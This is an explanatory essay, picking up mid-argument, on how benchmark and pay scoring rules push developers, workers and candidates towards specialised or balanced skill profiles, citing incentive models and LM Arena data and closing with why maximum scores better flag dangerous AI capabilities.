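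| Rule | Effort | Scores | Total score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 11, 0, 0 | 9.9, 0, 0 | 9.9 | 0 |
| Arithmetic mean | 9, 1, 1 | 9, 1, 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 3.7, 3.7, 3.7 | 5.7, 1.9, 1.9 | 9.6 | 1.9 |
| Harmonic mean | 2.1, 4.4, 4.4 | 4.4, 2.1, 2.1 | 8.6 | 2.1 |
| Minimum | 0.6, 5.2, 5.2 | 2.3, 2.3, 2.3 | 6.8 | 2.3 |

Under the arithmetic mean, the developer shifts effort towards mathematics until a little more effort would add the same number of points in every subject. Under the geometric mean, percentage gains matter instead of points. Doubling the effort on a subject raises its score by 41%, whatever the value of k, so the developer splits its effort equally. Under the minimum, it spends only 5% of its effort on mathematics, because that is enough to match its scores in the other two subjects.

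The arithmetic mean exaggerates the developer's natural advantage. Mathematics is three times as productive as coding, but the developer's mathematics score ends up nine times its coding score. For a power mean with exponent p, the ratio of the two scores is 3 to the power 2/(2 − p), which is 9 for the arithmetic mean, 3 for the geometric mean and about 2.1 for the harmonic mean. Once p reaches 2, the developer puts everything into mathematics, as it does under the maximum. If all three subjects were equally easy, every rule in the table except the maximum would lead to equal scores.

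Switching the scoring rule from the arithmetic mean to the minimum raises the lowest score from 1 to 2.3 but cuts the total by 38%. The geometric mean achieves about 70% of that improvement in the lowest score while reducing the total by about a third as much.

### When returns don't diminish

The arithmetic mean has a much stronger effect if each extra unit of effort adds as many points as the last. Suppose the score in each subject is k × effort. A unit then always adds three points in mathematics and one in each other subject, so the developer puts all 11 units into mathematics and scores (33, 0, 0). Scoring by the minimum would lead to a score of about 4.7 in each subject, a total 57% lower.

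An average can favour a generalist among existing models and still lead the generalist's developer to build a specialist. Suppose a model that scores 62 in every subject competes with model A, which scores 95 in mathematics and 45 and 40 in the other two subjects. The generalist wins, with a mean of 62 to A's 60. Its developer then gets 10 more units of effort, each worth three points in mathematics or one in another subject. Putting them all into mathematics raises the average most, so the next version scores 92 in mathematics and still 62 in the other two. The developer has no reason to improve the other subjects until mathematics reaches 100.

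Ecologists have studied the same problem in animals that eat two kinds of food. In 1962 Richard Levins asked when natural selection should favour an animal that is fairly good at using both foods over one that is very good at using one. His answer depends on the shape of the "fitness set", which contains every combination of abilities the animal could have. *The Evolution of Resource Specialization through Frequency-Dependent and Frequency-Independent Mechanisms* (Rueffler, Van Dooren and Metz, 2006) explains that the generalist does best if the set is convex, meaning its edge bulges outwards. If the edge curves inwards, a specialist in either food does better.

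They use a number z for the strength of the trade-off. In terms of effort, an animal that devotes a share u to one food has an ability of u to the power 1/z with that food, and the rest of its effort works the same way for the other food. A complete specialist has a total ability of 1. An animal that divides its effort equally has a total of:

- 1.41 if z = 2, where ability grows with the square root of effort, as in the first example
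- 1 if z = 1, where returns are constant
- 0.5 if z = 0.5, where ability grows with the square of effort

This is the same kind of dent that kept the balanced model R from winning under any weighted sum in the earlier example. R already existed in that example, but here the frontier consists of everything one developer could build, so a developer scored by a weighted sum would never build R.

The shape of the trade-off isn't always enough to predict the outcome. Ehrlich et al. (2017) point out that a trait may not improve survival in proportion to its size. Longer spines, for example, protect against grazing only up to a point. Scoring rules can have a similar effect. With z = 0.5, the geometric mean gives the generalist 0.25 and each specialist 0, so a developer would build the generalist even though its total is half that of a specialist. Levins also assumed that an animal's success doesn't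 depend on what other animals eat, which is like assuming that a developer has no rivals.

### Careers that depend on the best or the weakest skill

People face a similar choice when they decide which skills to learn. Lazear (2003), in *Entrepreneurship*, models two kinds of career. Specialists work for someone else and earn an income that depends on their best skill. Entrepreneurs need to know enough about every part of a business to hire the right people, so their income depends on their weakest skill:

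specialist's income = max(x₁, x₂)

entrepreneur's income = λ × min(x₁, x₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are a person's levels of two skills, and λ is the market value of entrepreneurial talent. If too few people start businesses, λ rises until enough people do.

Lazear compares two students with the same total on the SAT, the American college admission test. One scored 800 in mathematics and 400 in the verbal part, and the other scored 600 in both. If λ were 1.5, the first would earn 800 as a specialist and 600 as an entrepreneur, while the second would earn 600 as a specialist and 900 as an entrepreneur. The first student would start a business only if λ were above 2.

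The model also predicts that future specialists will improve only one skill, usually the one they are already best at. Future entrepreneurs will improve their weaker skill until it catches up, then work on both. Developers would act like the specialists if scored by the maximum and like the entrepreneurs if scored by the minimum.

To test this, Lazear used a survey of about 5,000 graduates of Stanford's business school that recorded every job they had held. People with fewer than three earlier roles were founders of the business in 3% of cases, compared with 29% for people with more than 16. Part of this gap reflects age, since older people have had more time to take on roles and to start businesses. But after Lazear took people's experience into account, the number of roles still strongly predicted how many businesses they had started.

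The evidence fits the theory that entrepreneurs need balanced skills, but it gives weaker support to the idea that people acquire those skills because of how entrepreneurs earn their money. Some entrepreneurs may have had broad abilities from the start, and Lazear accepts that his model is consistent with either explanation. Restlessness may also lead some people both to change roles often and to start businesses.

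### Important work that is hard to measure

In all these examples, the score covers everything that matters. Holmstrom and Milgrom study the case where it leaves something out. In their model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, and the employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured performance. The tasks are substitutes for the worker if putting more effort into one makes it harder to put effort into the others, for example because the worker gets tired or runs out of time.

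Take the earlier case of teachers paid for test scores, where the test covers basic skills but not creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a teacher would teach some of both without a bonus. If there is no random error in the test results, the best bonus for an extra hour's worth of basic skills is

B₁ − d × B₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of an extra hour spent on basic skills and on creative thinking, and d is the amount of time that each extra hour on basic skills takes away from creative thinking.

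Suppose an hour of either task is worth $30 and d is 0.5. The best bonus is then $15, half of what it would be if the tasks didn't compete. If an hour of creative thinking were worth $60, the best bonus would be zero. Above $60 it would be negative, so the school would do best to penalise good test results. Penalties rarely work in practice, because a teacher can easily make test results worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that the best choice is then no bonus.

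Random errors in the test are a further reason to keep the bonus small. They make the teacher's income less predictable, so the school has to offer higher pay to compensate. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach creative thinking, d is negative and the best bonus is higher.

The model can explain why contracts for home renovations rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and unpleasant. If the builder also needs to be careful and helpful, and the owner can't measure these qualities, a bonus for speed would draw the builder's attention away from them. In the extreme case, where the job is worthless without them, a fixed price is best even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. Contracts for commercial buildings often include such a bonus, which Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute to the buyers' ability to specify and check quality.

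Another solution is to divide the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two workers should give one of them the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and give the other the rest. This isn't possible if a single person or product has to do everything.

Some evidence suggests that people shift their effort between tasks in this way. Columbia Business School describes a study, *Incentives for Lawyers*, in which law firm partners concentrated on the hours they could bill to clients and neglected activities such as training junior colleagues. When a new pay system gave these activities more weight, the partners spent much more time on them and passed some of their billable work to others.

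### The best weights for an AI benchmark

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, apply this model to AI benchmarks. A designer publishes a weight for each item on a benchmark, such as a single test question, and a lab then decides how much to invest in different kinds of training. The designer wants to maximise the value of the resulting improvements to society, minus the cost of the training and the cost of the risk that the lab takes. The best weights are

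v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v* | The list of best weights, one for each item |
| w | The value to society of an extra point on each item |
| M | A table of how much the expected score on each item rises when the designer adds one unit of weight to that item or to another |
| Σ | A table of the random variation in the scores, including how far the scores on different items vary together |
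| r | How strongly the lab dislikes risk |
| ⁻¹ | The matrix inverse, which plays the role of division |

M combines two other tables, A and C, in the formula M = AC⁻¹Aᵀ. A lists how many points each kind of training adds to each item, and Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. C describes the cost of training, which rises with the square of the effort, so doubling an improvement quadruples its cost, as in the first example.

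With only one item, the formula becomes

v* = xw / (x + rs)

where x is how easily the lab can improve the item and s is the variance of its score. If w, r and s are all 1, the best weight is 0.5 for an item with x = 1 and 0.8 for one with x = 4. A noisy item should count for less because the lab may invest heavily and still get a bad result by chance. If an item is easy to improve, the same weight leads to more improvement, so the risk is more worthwhile.

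If there is no noise, or the lab doesn't mind risk, the best weights are w, the values to society. These weights don't depend on how easy each criterion is to improve, because the lab already takes its own training costs into account.

With several items, the best weight for an item also depends on how training for one affects the others. Suppose a benchmark has two items and society values only the second. In M, each has an improvability of 1, and adding a unit of weight to either raises the other by 0.5 points. The variance is 0.25 for the first item and 4 for the second, and r is 1. The best weights are 1/3 for the first item and 1/6 for the second. The first item gets twice the weight, even though society doesn't value it, because it is a much more reliable way to reward training that improves both.

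If the two items compete for the lab's effort, so that weight on one lowers the other by 0.5 points, the first item's best weight becomes −1/3. This negative weight is a penalty, like the one for good test scores in the teaching example.

Haupt and colleagues then examine the items in OLMES, a collection of multiple-choice benchmarks that covers science, mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. They estimate each of the three quantities from a different source:

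- **Value to society:** a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they would like AI to take over or help with. An AI model matched the benchmark items to kinds of work.
- **Ease of improvement:** a family of small language models that differ in how much training they had of each type.
- **Noise:** repeated training runs of an even smaller model that differ only in their random starting conditions.

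Weighted by importance, only 6% of the links between items and kinds of work are in areas where workers welcome both automation and assistance, and 27–29% are in areas where they want little or no AI involvement. Each of the 52 mathematics items in the sample is dominated, meaning that at least one general-knowledge item scores higher on both measures of workers' wishes.

For half of the items, the cheapest way to improve performance is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning is cheapest for 35% and pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for 14%. Items in the pretraining group typically cost 29 times as much to improve as those in the fine-tuning group. Haupt and colleagues conclude that weighting all items equally would steer labs towards those that respond to fine-tuning, and that a benchmark designed with incentives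 in mind would reduce this distortion.

The second part of that conclusion doesn't follow from the formula. Other things being equal, the formula gives more weight to items that are easy to improve, which would push labs further towards fine-tuning. The best weights would favour items that are hard to improve only if those were more valuable or less noisy, and the study doesn't calculate the weights.

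The noise estimates are highest for benchmarks such as HellaSwag, whose wrong answers are designed to look plausible to weak models. HellaSwag items are about three times as noisy as MMLU items after adjustment for difficulty. But the estimates come from a 410-million-parameter model, and the same items may be much less noisy for today's leading systems, which are far larger.

The measure of value is also narrow, as Haupt and colleagues acknowledge. It leaves out consumers, scientists and safety, and a mathematics question may be useful even if few workers want help with anything like it. Matching items to work is also uncertain. When two people matched a sample of 28 items, they agreed only moderately, and the AI model's matches agreed with each person's about as well as the two people's agreed with each other. The study is more useful for thinking about weights than for deciding which benchmarks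 to drop.

### Weights that suit one developer but not another

Haupt and colleagues consider only linear scores, in which every item adds to the total separately. They extend the model to other relationships between effort, cost and performance, but the designer still has to use a weighted sum. A weighted sum can work well if the designer knows which improvements are easy for the developer.

In the first example, weights in the ratio 1 : 9 : 9 would lead the developer to the same balanced scores as the minimum, 2.3 in each subject. Suppose another developer finds coding easiest, with k = (1, 3, 1). The same weights would lead it to scores of about (0.1, 9.4, 1.0), even more uneven than the (1, 9, 1) it would choose under equal weights. The minimum would lead both developers to build a balanced model, and the designer wouldn't need to know which subject either found easiest.

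MacDonald and Marx (2001), in *Adverse Specialization*, study this problem in employment. The tasks are substitutes for the worker but complements for the employer, who needs all of them done well. They find that the best contract makes the tasks complements for the worker too, by giving large rewards only for success on several tasks.

Suppose a worker who spends all her time on one of two tasks has a 90% chance of success if she chooses the first and a 60% chance if she chooses the second. Her chance of success on each task is proportional to the time she spends on it. If the employer pays $100 for each success, she earns most on average by spending all her time on the first task, and never succeeds at both. If the employer pays only when she succeeds at both, her chance of being paid is the product of the two chances. She does best to divide her time equally, which gives her a 45% chance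 on the first task, 30% on the second and 13.5% on both.

The same contract would make someone with the opposite strengths divide their time equally, for the same reason that a geometric mean would.

The drawback is that the worker gets nothing 86.5% of the time. To match the $90 she could expect under the other contract, the reward for a double success would have to be about $667. She also averages 0.75 successes instead of 0.9. This contract is a good deal for the employer only if one success is worth little without the other.

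MacDonald and Marx also find that under the best contract, there are usually some cases where more success doesn't mean more pay. Such a contract could be hard to explain to workers, and those who can hide a success may have a reason to do so.

### Keeping the weights uncertain

Another way to encourage balance is to use a weighted sum but keep the worker uncertain about the weights. The idea goes back at least to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't tell which parts the examiners would test. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work out when hiding the weights is better than announcing them.

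In Ederer and colleagues' model, a worker has two tasks and finds one easier, but the employer doesn't know which. If both tasks have the same known bonus, the worker does only the easier one. The employer could pay more for the harder task, but which task is harder depends on the worker. Offering a choice of contracts doesn't solve this, because at least one type of worker would prefer the contract meant for the other. Ederer and colleagues prove that no set of contracts with known weights can make both types work on both tasks.

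Suppose instead that the employer promises to toss a coin after the work is done and pay a bonus for only one of the tasks. A worker who dislikes risk will want to have done reasonably well on both. If the worker does some of each task, the gap between the two efforts is

ln(c) / (r × b)

where c is how many times as costly effort is on the harder task, r is how strongly the worker dislikes risk and b is the bonus per unit of performance.

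In this example, a worker with risk aversion r = 0.1 finds one task 20% harder than the other per unit of effort. If each task earns a known bonus of $5 per unit, the worker puts 5 units of effort into the easier task and none into the harder one. If a coin toss decides which task earns a bonus of $10 per unit, the worker puts about 2.2 units into the easier task and 2.0 into the harder one.

The worker now faces more risk, mostly from measurement error. Independent errors partly cancel out with $5 on each task, but not with $10 on just one. If the errors have a variance of 1, the extra pay needed to make up for this risk doubles from $2.50 to $5. The coin toss adds only about 4 cents, because the worker has made the two efforts so similar that the result hardly matters.

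Known weights are better if the employer knows which task the worker finds easier, or doesn't need the two efforts to be balanced. They are also better if the worker minds risk too little for the coin toss to change what they do. Uncertain weights are most useful if the employer strongly values balance and the worker has only a slight preference between the tasks. They also work well if measurement errors are small, or if the errors on the two tasks are so similar that using both measures would hardly reduce the risk.

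Ederer and colleagues give the example of law school rankings by the magazine *U.S. News*, which published the weight of each factor. Some schools admitted fewer full-time students to raise their median entrance score, and some created jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figures. Legal scholars suggested making the method less transparent. If the weights were uncertain, schools might attend to more of the factors, but they could still manipulate each one.

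In AI benchmarks, the effect of uncertain weights depends heavily on how much developers dislike risk. Haupt and colleagues assume that developers are risk-averse, because training runs are expensive and unpredictable. But a large company may care less about the weights in any one benchmark than a worker does about a month's pay, in which case uncertain weights would do little to make its models more balanced.

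Frequently drawing new weights would also weaken the effect, because good and bad luck would tend to cancel out. Suppose the employer in the example tosses the coin 12 times and pays a twelfth of the bonus according to each result. The gap between the two efforts becomes 12 times as large, and the worker chooses efforts of about 3.3 and 1.1. With 25 tosses or more, the worker does only the easier task, as when the weights are known.

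## How competing developers respond to each other

When developers are scored on their average across tests, they gain from every extra point, whatever their rivals do. When the reward depends on beating rivals, a point matters only if it changes who wins, so ten more points on a test that a model already wins easily add almost nothing. Developers then have to consider their rivals' scores on each test as well as the scoring rule.

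### Promises to voters and skill on tasks

*Incentives to Cultivate Favored Minorities Under Alternative Electoral Systems* (Myerson, 1993) studies election candidates who face a similar choice. Each candidate has a fixed budget of favours, one per voter on average, and can spread them evenly or concentrate them on a minority. Voters differ only in what they are offered, and each prefers the candidate who offers them the most. Each candidate chooses a distribution and draws every voter's offer from it at random, so rivals can't tell which voters will get large offers.

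This applies to a benchmark if tasks replace voters, developers replace candidates and levels of skill replace favours. The voting rule then determines how much each rank on a task counts.

Perfectly even offers are easy to beat. If one of two candidates offers 1 to everybody, the other can offer 1.1 to 90% of voters and almost nothing to the rest, and win 90% of the votes. In equilibrium, no candidate can gain by shifting favours between voters, so the expected points from a voter must rise in proportion to the offer. For five developers with an average skill of 1, this condition gives:

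| Points on each task | Highest skill | Median skill | Tasks with less than half the average skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only for first place | 5 | 0.31 | 56% |
| Borda | 2 | 1 | 25% |
| For every place except last | 1.25 | 1.17 | 12% |

Rewarding only first places produces very uneven skill profiles, and adding rivals makes them more uneven. With ten developers, the median skill falls to about 0.02, while under Borda it stays at 1. Giertz, who uses the same model to study income inequality, also reports that promises under plurality voting become more unequal with more competitors. Myerson found the most unequal promises under rules that can guarantee seats for minorities in multi-seat elections.

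Uneven profiles help the field as a whole by making it harder for all developers to neglect the same tasks. Myerson's 1999 lecture describes a simpler model by Cox with only two positions. Here, each position would be a model built for one of two kinds of task. Cox's threshold is the largest share of tasks that all developers can neglect without giving one of them a reason to switch. With five developers, the threshold is 20% if only first place counts, 50% under Borda, and 80% if every place except last earns a point.

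A developer that switches to the tasks the others neglect comes first on those tasks and last on all the rest. If only first place counts, five developers average 0.2 points per task, so switching raises a developer's score once the neglected tasks make up more than 20% of the total. If the rule mainly penalises last places, a developer that switches loses so much on the other tasks that all the developers may ignore even a majority of tasks.

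### Users who choose a model for each task

In both election models, whoever ranks first with a voter is certain of that voter's top score. Donahue and Raghavan instead assume that AI users choose a model for each task and sometimes choose wrongly. With two models, the share of users who choose the first is

1 / (1 + e^(−(v − r)/β))

where v and r are the two models' scores and β measures how error-prone users are. If β is 1, a one-point lead attracts 73% of users and a three-point lead 95%. As β approaches 0, users always pick the better model.

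In the main example, an existing model scores 5 on each of two tasks, and β is 1. A newcomer has a fixed number of points to divide between the tasks and wants the highest average win rate, meaning the share of users who choose it. The last column below gives the average quality that users get from the models they choose, which is 5 before the newcomer arrives.

| Newcomer's points | Scores | Average win rate | Quality for users |
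|---|---|---|---|
| 8, spread evenly | 4, 4 | 0.27 | 4.7 |
| 8, all on one task | 8, 0 | 0.48 | 6.4 |
| 12, spread evenly | 6, 6 | 0.73 | 5.7 |
| 12, all on one task | 12, 0 | 0.50 | 8.5 |

A newcomer with 8 points trails on both tasks if it splits them evenly, so it does better to specialise in one task and win it. With 12 points, it can lead on both, and specialising would waste most of its points on a seven-point lead that attracts few extra users. The better strategy changes at 10 points, the existing model's total, where every split gives a win rate of 0.50.

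Users are better off with the specialist in both cases. Users' gain on a task is the share who choose the new model times the difference between its score and the quality they had before. Both factors grow with the new model's score, so users gain most if the newcomer puts all its points into one task, and they can keep using the existing model for the other.

This result relies on points moving freely from one task to another at a constant rate. If each score has a ceiling, the newcomer that is best for users reaches the ceiling on one task, then on the next, until its points run out.

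Donahue and Raghavan prove that a strong enough newcomer always maximises its win rate by winning equally often on every task. Against a single rival with the same score on each task, the newcomer is always strong enough if its total score is twice the rival's and never if its total is lower than the rival's. Both thresholds rise when there are more rivals.

A model can have equal win rates on two tasks without having equal scores. If the existing model scores (3, 7) and a newcomer has 14 points to divide between the tasks, the newcomer's best profile is (5, 9), which gives it a two-point lead and a win rate of 0.88 on both. The newcomer is then as specialised as its rival, with the same four-point gap between tasks. Competition for win rate can therefore produce a generalist or a specialist, depending on the existing model.

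The same pressure applies when two developers make small improvements to existing models. Extra quality attracts the most users on the task where users are evenly split between the models, which is the same task for both developers. If one model scores 8 on the first task and 5 on the second, and the other scores 5 on both, both developers will work on the second task, where the scores are equal. Users would gain more if the first developer improved its model on the first task, where it is already stronger, and left the second task to its rival.

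Improving a weak model can hurt users. If one model scores 5 on a task and the other rises from 1 to 4, the average quality that users get falls from 4.92 to 4.73, because more of them now choose the worse model by mistake. Adding a model can also hurt users, even if its total score is higher than that of any existing model. In one of Donahue and Raghavan's examples, users do slightly better with two models that score (8, 5) and (5, 8) than they do when a third model that scores (6, 8.1) is added.

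### Rewarding quality as well as wins

Donahue and Raghavan's remedy is weighted win rate, which multiplies a model's win rate on each task by the quality of its answers there. In the 12-point example, the even newcomer scores 6 × 0.73 on each task, or 8.8 in total. The specialist now scores higher, with about 12 on one task and nothing on the other.

Weighted win rate gives each of a developer's points the win rate of the task it is on. Putting every point into the task with the weakest competition gives them all the highest win rate the developer could reach on any task, so no other division can do better.

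Weighted win rate favours the task where the new model would attract the most users. Users also care how much better the model is than what they had, so they would sometimes choose a different task. Donahue and Raghavan show that the resulting loss to users is at most the difference in existing quality between the two tasks.

They also prove that users are strictly better off under weighted win rate whenever a newcomer is strong enough for their theorem on equal win rates to apply. The result is weaker for small improvements by two competing developers, because weighted win rate leads them to work on different tasks only if their models are already different enough. In the (8, 5) and (5, 5) example, both would still work on the second task. Weighted win rate can do worse than plain win rate, but only when one model is so far behind on both tasks that improving it on either would hurt users.

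Weighted win rate needs a measure of how good each answer is, such as a score out of 10 or a star rating. Leaderboards use win rates partly because people are better at saying which of two answers they prefer than at scoring one. Weighted win rate also gives a developer no reason to withhold a useless answer, because the answer scores nothing whether or not it is withheld, even though some users will choose it by mistake if it is shown.

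The result also depends on where the quality scale sets zero, as it does with a geometric mean. Adding 10 points to every answer in the 12-point example would not change the users' choices, but the newcomer that spreads evenly would then earn 23.4 and the specialist 22.0. A rating scale that gives fairly high scores even to useless answers could therefore bring back the incentive to spread.

Donahue and Raghavan tested their results on MT-Bench-101, which scores models out of 10 on 13 conversational tasks. They left out GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because these beat the other models on most tasks and would have made choosing between models trivial. They then calculated the best profile for a newcomer with 120 points against the three weakest models.

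| Goal | Scores on the 13 tasks |
|---|---|
| Win rate | 10 on six or more tasks, the rest from 6.06 to 9.88 |
| Weighted win rate | 10 on twelve tasks, 0 on one |
| Benefit to users | 10 on twelve tasks, no answer on one |

When plain win rate was the scoring rule, the newcomer's win rate was about 0.96 on every task where the ceiling of 10 allowed it. A model with full marks on 12 of 13 tasks is closer to a generalist with one serious gap than to a specialist, though Donahue and Raghavan describe the other two profiles as more specialised. They chose the 120 points to show the pattern their theory predicts, so the experiment illustrates the theory but doesn't test how often developers are in this position.

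They also compared every pair of models in the data, assuming that each developer slightly improved its model on the task that would raise its score most. Weighted win rate never produced a smaller immediate gain for users than plain win rate. These are calculations of what developers would do, and no real developer was responding to either rule.

### Platforms that choose from the same models

Rewarding quality along with market share doesn't guarantee variety. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) studies platforms, such as cloud services and design tools, that choose which AI model to offer from a shared pool. A platform's payoff is its share of users multiplied by the quality they get, which has the same form as weighted win rate. The main version of the game assumes users never choose a worse platform by mistake.

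With two equally common types of user, the outcome depends on whether each model serves one type best:

| Case | First model's scores | Second model's scores | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different strengths | 0.90, 0.35 | 0.85, 0.80 | Each platform offers a different model |
| Second model better for everyone | 0.60, 0.65 | 0.70, 0.95 | Both offer the second model |

The second model's average is 0.20 higher than the first's in both cases. In the first case, a platform earns 0.45 by offering the first model to the users it suits best, compared with about 0.41 if both platforms offer the second. A lead of only 0.05 with half of the users keeps the first model on offer.

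A large majority of one type can remove this variety. If one model is best for the majority by some margin, and the models differ by no more than that margin for everyone else, both platforms can settle on that model once the majority reaches two thirds. In a benchmark, the equivalent would be one kind of task having most of the weight.

Wei and colleagues also give an example where a third model is added to the first case. Both platforms switch to it, and average quality for users falls from 0.85 to 0.84. These results don't contradict Donahue and Raghavan's, because platforms can only choose from models that already exist, while a developer can build a specialist to fill a gap. But they show that weighted win rate is less likely to increase variety when developers have few possible models to choose from.

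Scoring rules can also reward originality directly. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, uses the word game Scattergories. Players name something that fits a prompt, such as a fish beginning with S, and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. If everyone answers "salmon" because their AI model suggests it, nobody scores. Stronger competition makes answers more varied, though still less varied than would be best for the players as a group. A model that gives the best answers when only one player uses it can do badly once rivals use it too. Most AI leaderboards do not penalise models for resembling a rival.

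### Developers with different strengths

In Donahue and Raghavan's model, every developer can exchange points between tasks at the same rate. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, let developers differ in what they find easy. Each developer decides how much to invest in each capability, and a "production function" turns that investment into scores. A developer's payoff is its win rate across capabilities, weighted by how much each one counts on the leaderboard, minus the cost of the investment.

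If two developers have the same production function, there is an equilibrium in which they build identical profiles. If their production functions are similar, their profiles will be similar too, provided that small differences between developers don't cause large changes in what they build.

Comparative advantage can keep developers focused on different capabilities. In one example, two developers invest in two equally important capabilities. Each developer is four times as productive in one capability as in the other, and their strengths are opposite. Returns diminish because a score depends on the logarithm of 1 plus the investment. Each unit of investment costs 1/18.

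In equilibrium, each developer invests one unit in its strong capability and nothing in the other. A little more investment in the strong capability would return 1/18 per unit, the same as its cost. In the weak capability it would return only 1/36, so neither developer has a reason to invest there. If the developers' advantage were less than twofold, investing in the weak capability would be worthwhile and this would no longer be an equilibrium.

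Developers with different strengths can still end up with similar models. In another example, one capability carries 65% of the weight, and the two developers each have a different kind of investment that works better for improving it. They put all their money into different kinds of investment but end up with almost the same profile, about (0.022, 0.326) and (0.021, 0.292).

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Donahue and Raghavan find that win rate makes models alike when no developer has a comparative advantage, and Raman and colleagues also find that developers with similar production functions build similar models. Raman and colleagues' main results assume that returns diminish fast enough to rule out the all-or-nothing choice that makes Donahue and Raghavan's weak newcomer specialise.

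A comparative advantage may also have only a modest effect on a strong developer. Suppose the rival again scores 5 on both tasks and the newcomer has 12 units of effort. A point on the first task now takes two thirds of a unit and a point on the second takes twice as much, so an even model would still score (6, 6). The newcomer's best profile is about (6.9, 5.6), with an average win rate of 0.75. Under a mean score with no ceiling, the same developer would put all its effort into the first task and score (18, 0). Developers competing on win rate can thus keep lasting strengths while their models stay fairly balanced.

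Raman and colleagues also find that the gaps between rivals' overall levels shrink to nothing if developers keep making enough progress where they are behind and further investment brings ever smaller gains. One set of conditions that guarantees this assumes that a developer trailing in a capability can improve it a lot through any kind of investment. That is a demanding assumption, since some kinds of investment may do nothing for a given capability.

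### LM Arena ratings from 2024 to 2026

Raman and colleagues studied what has happened in practice using ratings from LM Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. Of the 28 categories, the researchers focused on eight with consistent data, including coding, mathematics and creative writing.

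One analysis took each developer's highest-rated model and removed differences in overall strength and in the typical rating for each category, leaving a profile of relative strengths and weaknesses. On average, developers' profiles were about as similar to each other as profiles made by shuffling the results at random, so there was little sign that developers were all building the same kind of model.

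Some developers' models had similar strengths. Google's and Meta's models were relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations, and weaker in coding and mathematics. OpenAI's and Anthropic's were stronger at following instructions and handling longer requests.

Some strengths and weaknesses also lasted. In 29 of 104 developer-category pairs, the developer was above its expected level in every quarter or below it in every quarter. If each quarter were an independent coin toss, one would expect fewer than one such case. The quarters aren't independent, since the same model can stay at the top of a developer's range for months, but that probably doesn't explain all 29. The overall size of these strengths and weaknesses grew and then shrank.

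Developers also tended to catch up where they were behind. Raman and colleagues looked at 106 releases of new top models by 12 developers. For every 10 rating points a developer trailed its best rival in a category, its next model improved by an extra 4.8 points there, a catch-up coefficient of 0.48. The coefficient was positive for 10 of the 12 developers.

This catch-up is compatible with lasting strengths because the researchers' calculation allows each developer its own usual rate of improvement in each category. A coefficient of 0.48 therefore means that developers recover quickly when they fall further behind than usual, though a developer can still have a permanent weakness in, say, mathematics.

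Noise could explain part of the apparent catch-up. A model rated too low by chance appears further behind than it is, and its successor then appears to improve more than it did. To measure this effect, the researchers split 116,257 votes into random halves and rated the same models on each half. Noise alone produced a coefficient of about 0.10, and the 0.48 is already corrected for it. The corrected figure may still be too high, because each release is compared with its developer's own average. With only about nine releases per developer, that comparison tends to exaggerate how fast low scores recover.

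The field has also become more crowded at the top. From July 2024 to September 2026, the gap between the leading model and lower-ranked ones shrank considerably:

| Compared with the leader | Fall in the gap |
|---|---|
| 10th-ranked model | 53% |
| 20th-ranked model | 61% |
| 50th-ranked model | 66% |

More models would narrow these gaps even if developers were no closer in ability, because tenth place out of 200 is nearer the top than tenth out of 50. But the number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader also rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, so the crowding isn't only due to a few companies releasing more models.

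Use of models also spread out. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, the effective number of developers in use rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. This number is four when four developers have equal shares, and lower when one of them dominates. Users may be matching models to tasks, as Donahue and Raghavan assume, but they may also be choosing on price or speed. OpenRouter covers only part of the market, and some of its traffic comes from software that picks a model automatically.

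### Whether leaderboards cause the pattern

Raman and colleagues state that their data don't show that leaderboards caused these changes. They had no comparison group of developers without leaderboards, and the trends could have other causes. Developers learn from each other's published research, hire each other's staff and sell to many of the same customers, all of which could help those behind to catch up.

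One of Raman and colleagues' own checks also weakens the evidence that developers respond to rivals. A developer can be far behind in a category because its own model is weak there or because its best rival is unusually strong. When the researchers separated the two, a stronger rival did not predict a stronger new model (estimated effect −0.08, standard error 0.12). Most of the catch-up seems to come from developers improving their own weak areas, which they might do without any competition.

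Competition may still have an effect, because the theory doesn't imply that developers should always work hardest where a rival is furthest ahead. In Donahue and Raghavan's model, the incentive to improve is strongest where two AI models are level, and it changes little over the gaps common at the top of LM Arena. An AI model that trails by 100 rating points still wins about 36% of comparisons, and a small improvement raises its win rate only 8% less than it would in an even contest. Developers competing for win rate would then mostly choose the category that is easiest to improve, which is often one where they are weak.

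A better test would compare categories before and after a leaderboard changed their weights. If developers respond to the leaderboard, they should shift effort towards the categories that gained weight. The developers who can most easily improve in those categories should shift the most.

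## Scores for dangerous capabilities

A high score is normally good in mathematics or coding, but it is bad when the test measures a dangerous ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. One dangerous ability can be enough for a disaster, so the most important score in a profile becomes the highest rather than the lowest.

Suppose testers score two AI systems from 0 to 100 on four hazards, and a system becomes dangerous at 70 on any of them.

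| System | Hazard scores | Mean | Geometric mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 90, 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 17.3 | 90 |
| Even | 35, 35, 35, 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |

The mean makes the uneven system look safer, even though only that system crosses the danger level. Its three low scores pull down the average, but a system that can break into power stations is no less dangerous because it is bad at chemistry. Using the maximum score or a separate threshold for each hazard correctly identifies the uneven system as dangerous.

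The mean becomes a worse measure of danger when testers add categories in which a system scores low. If they add six more hazards and the uneven system scores 10 on each, its mean falls from 30 to 18, while its maximum stays at 90.

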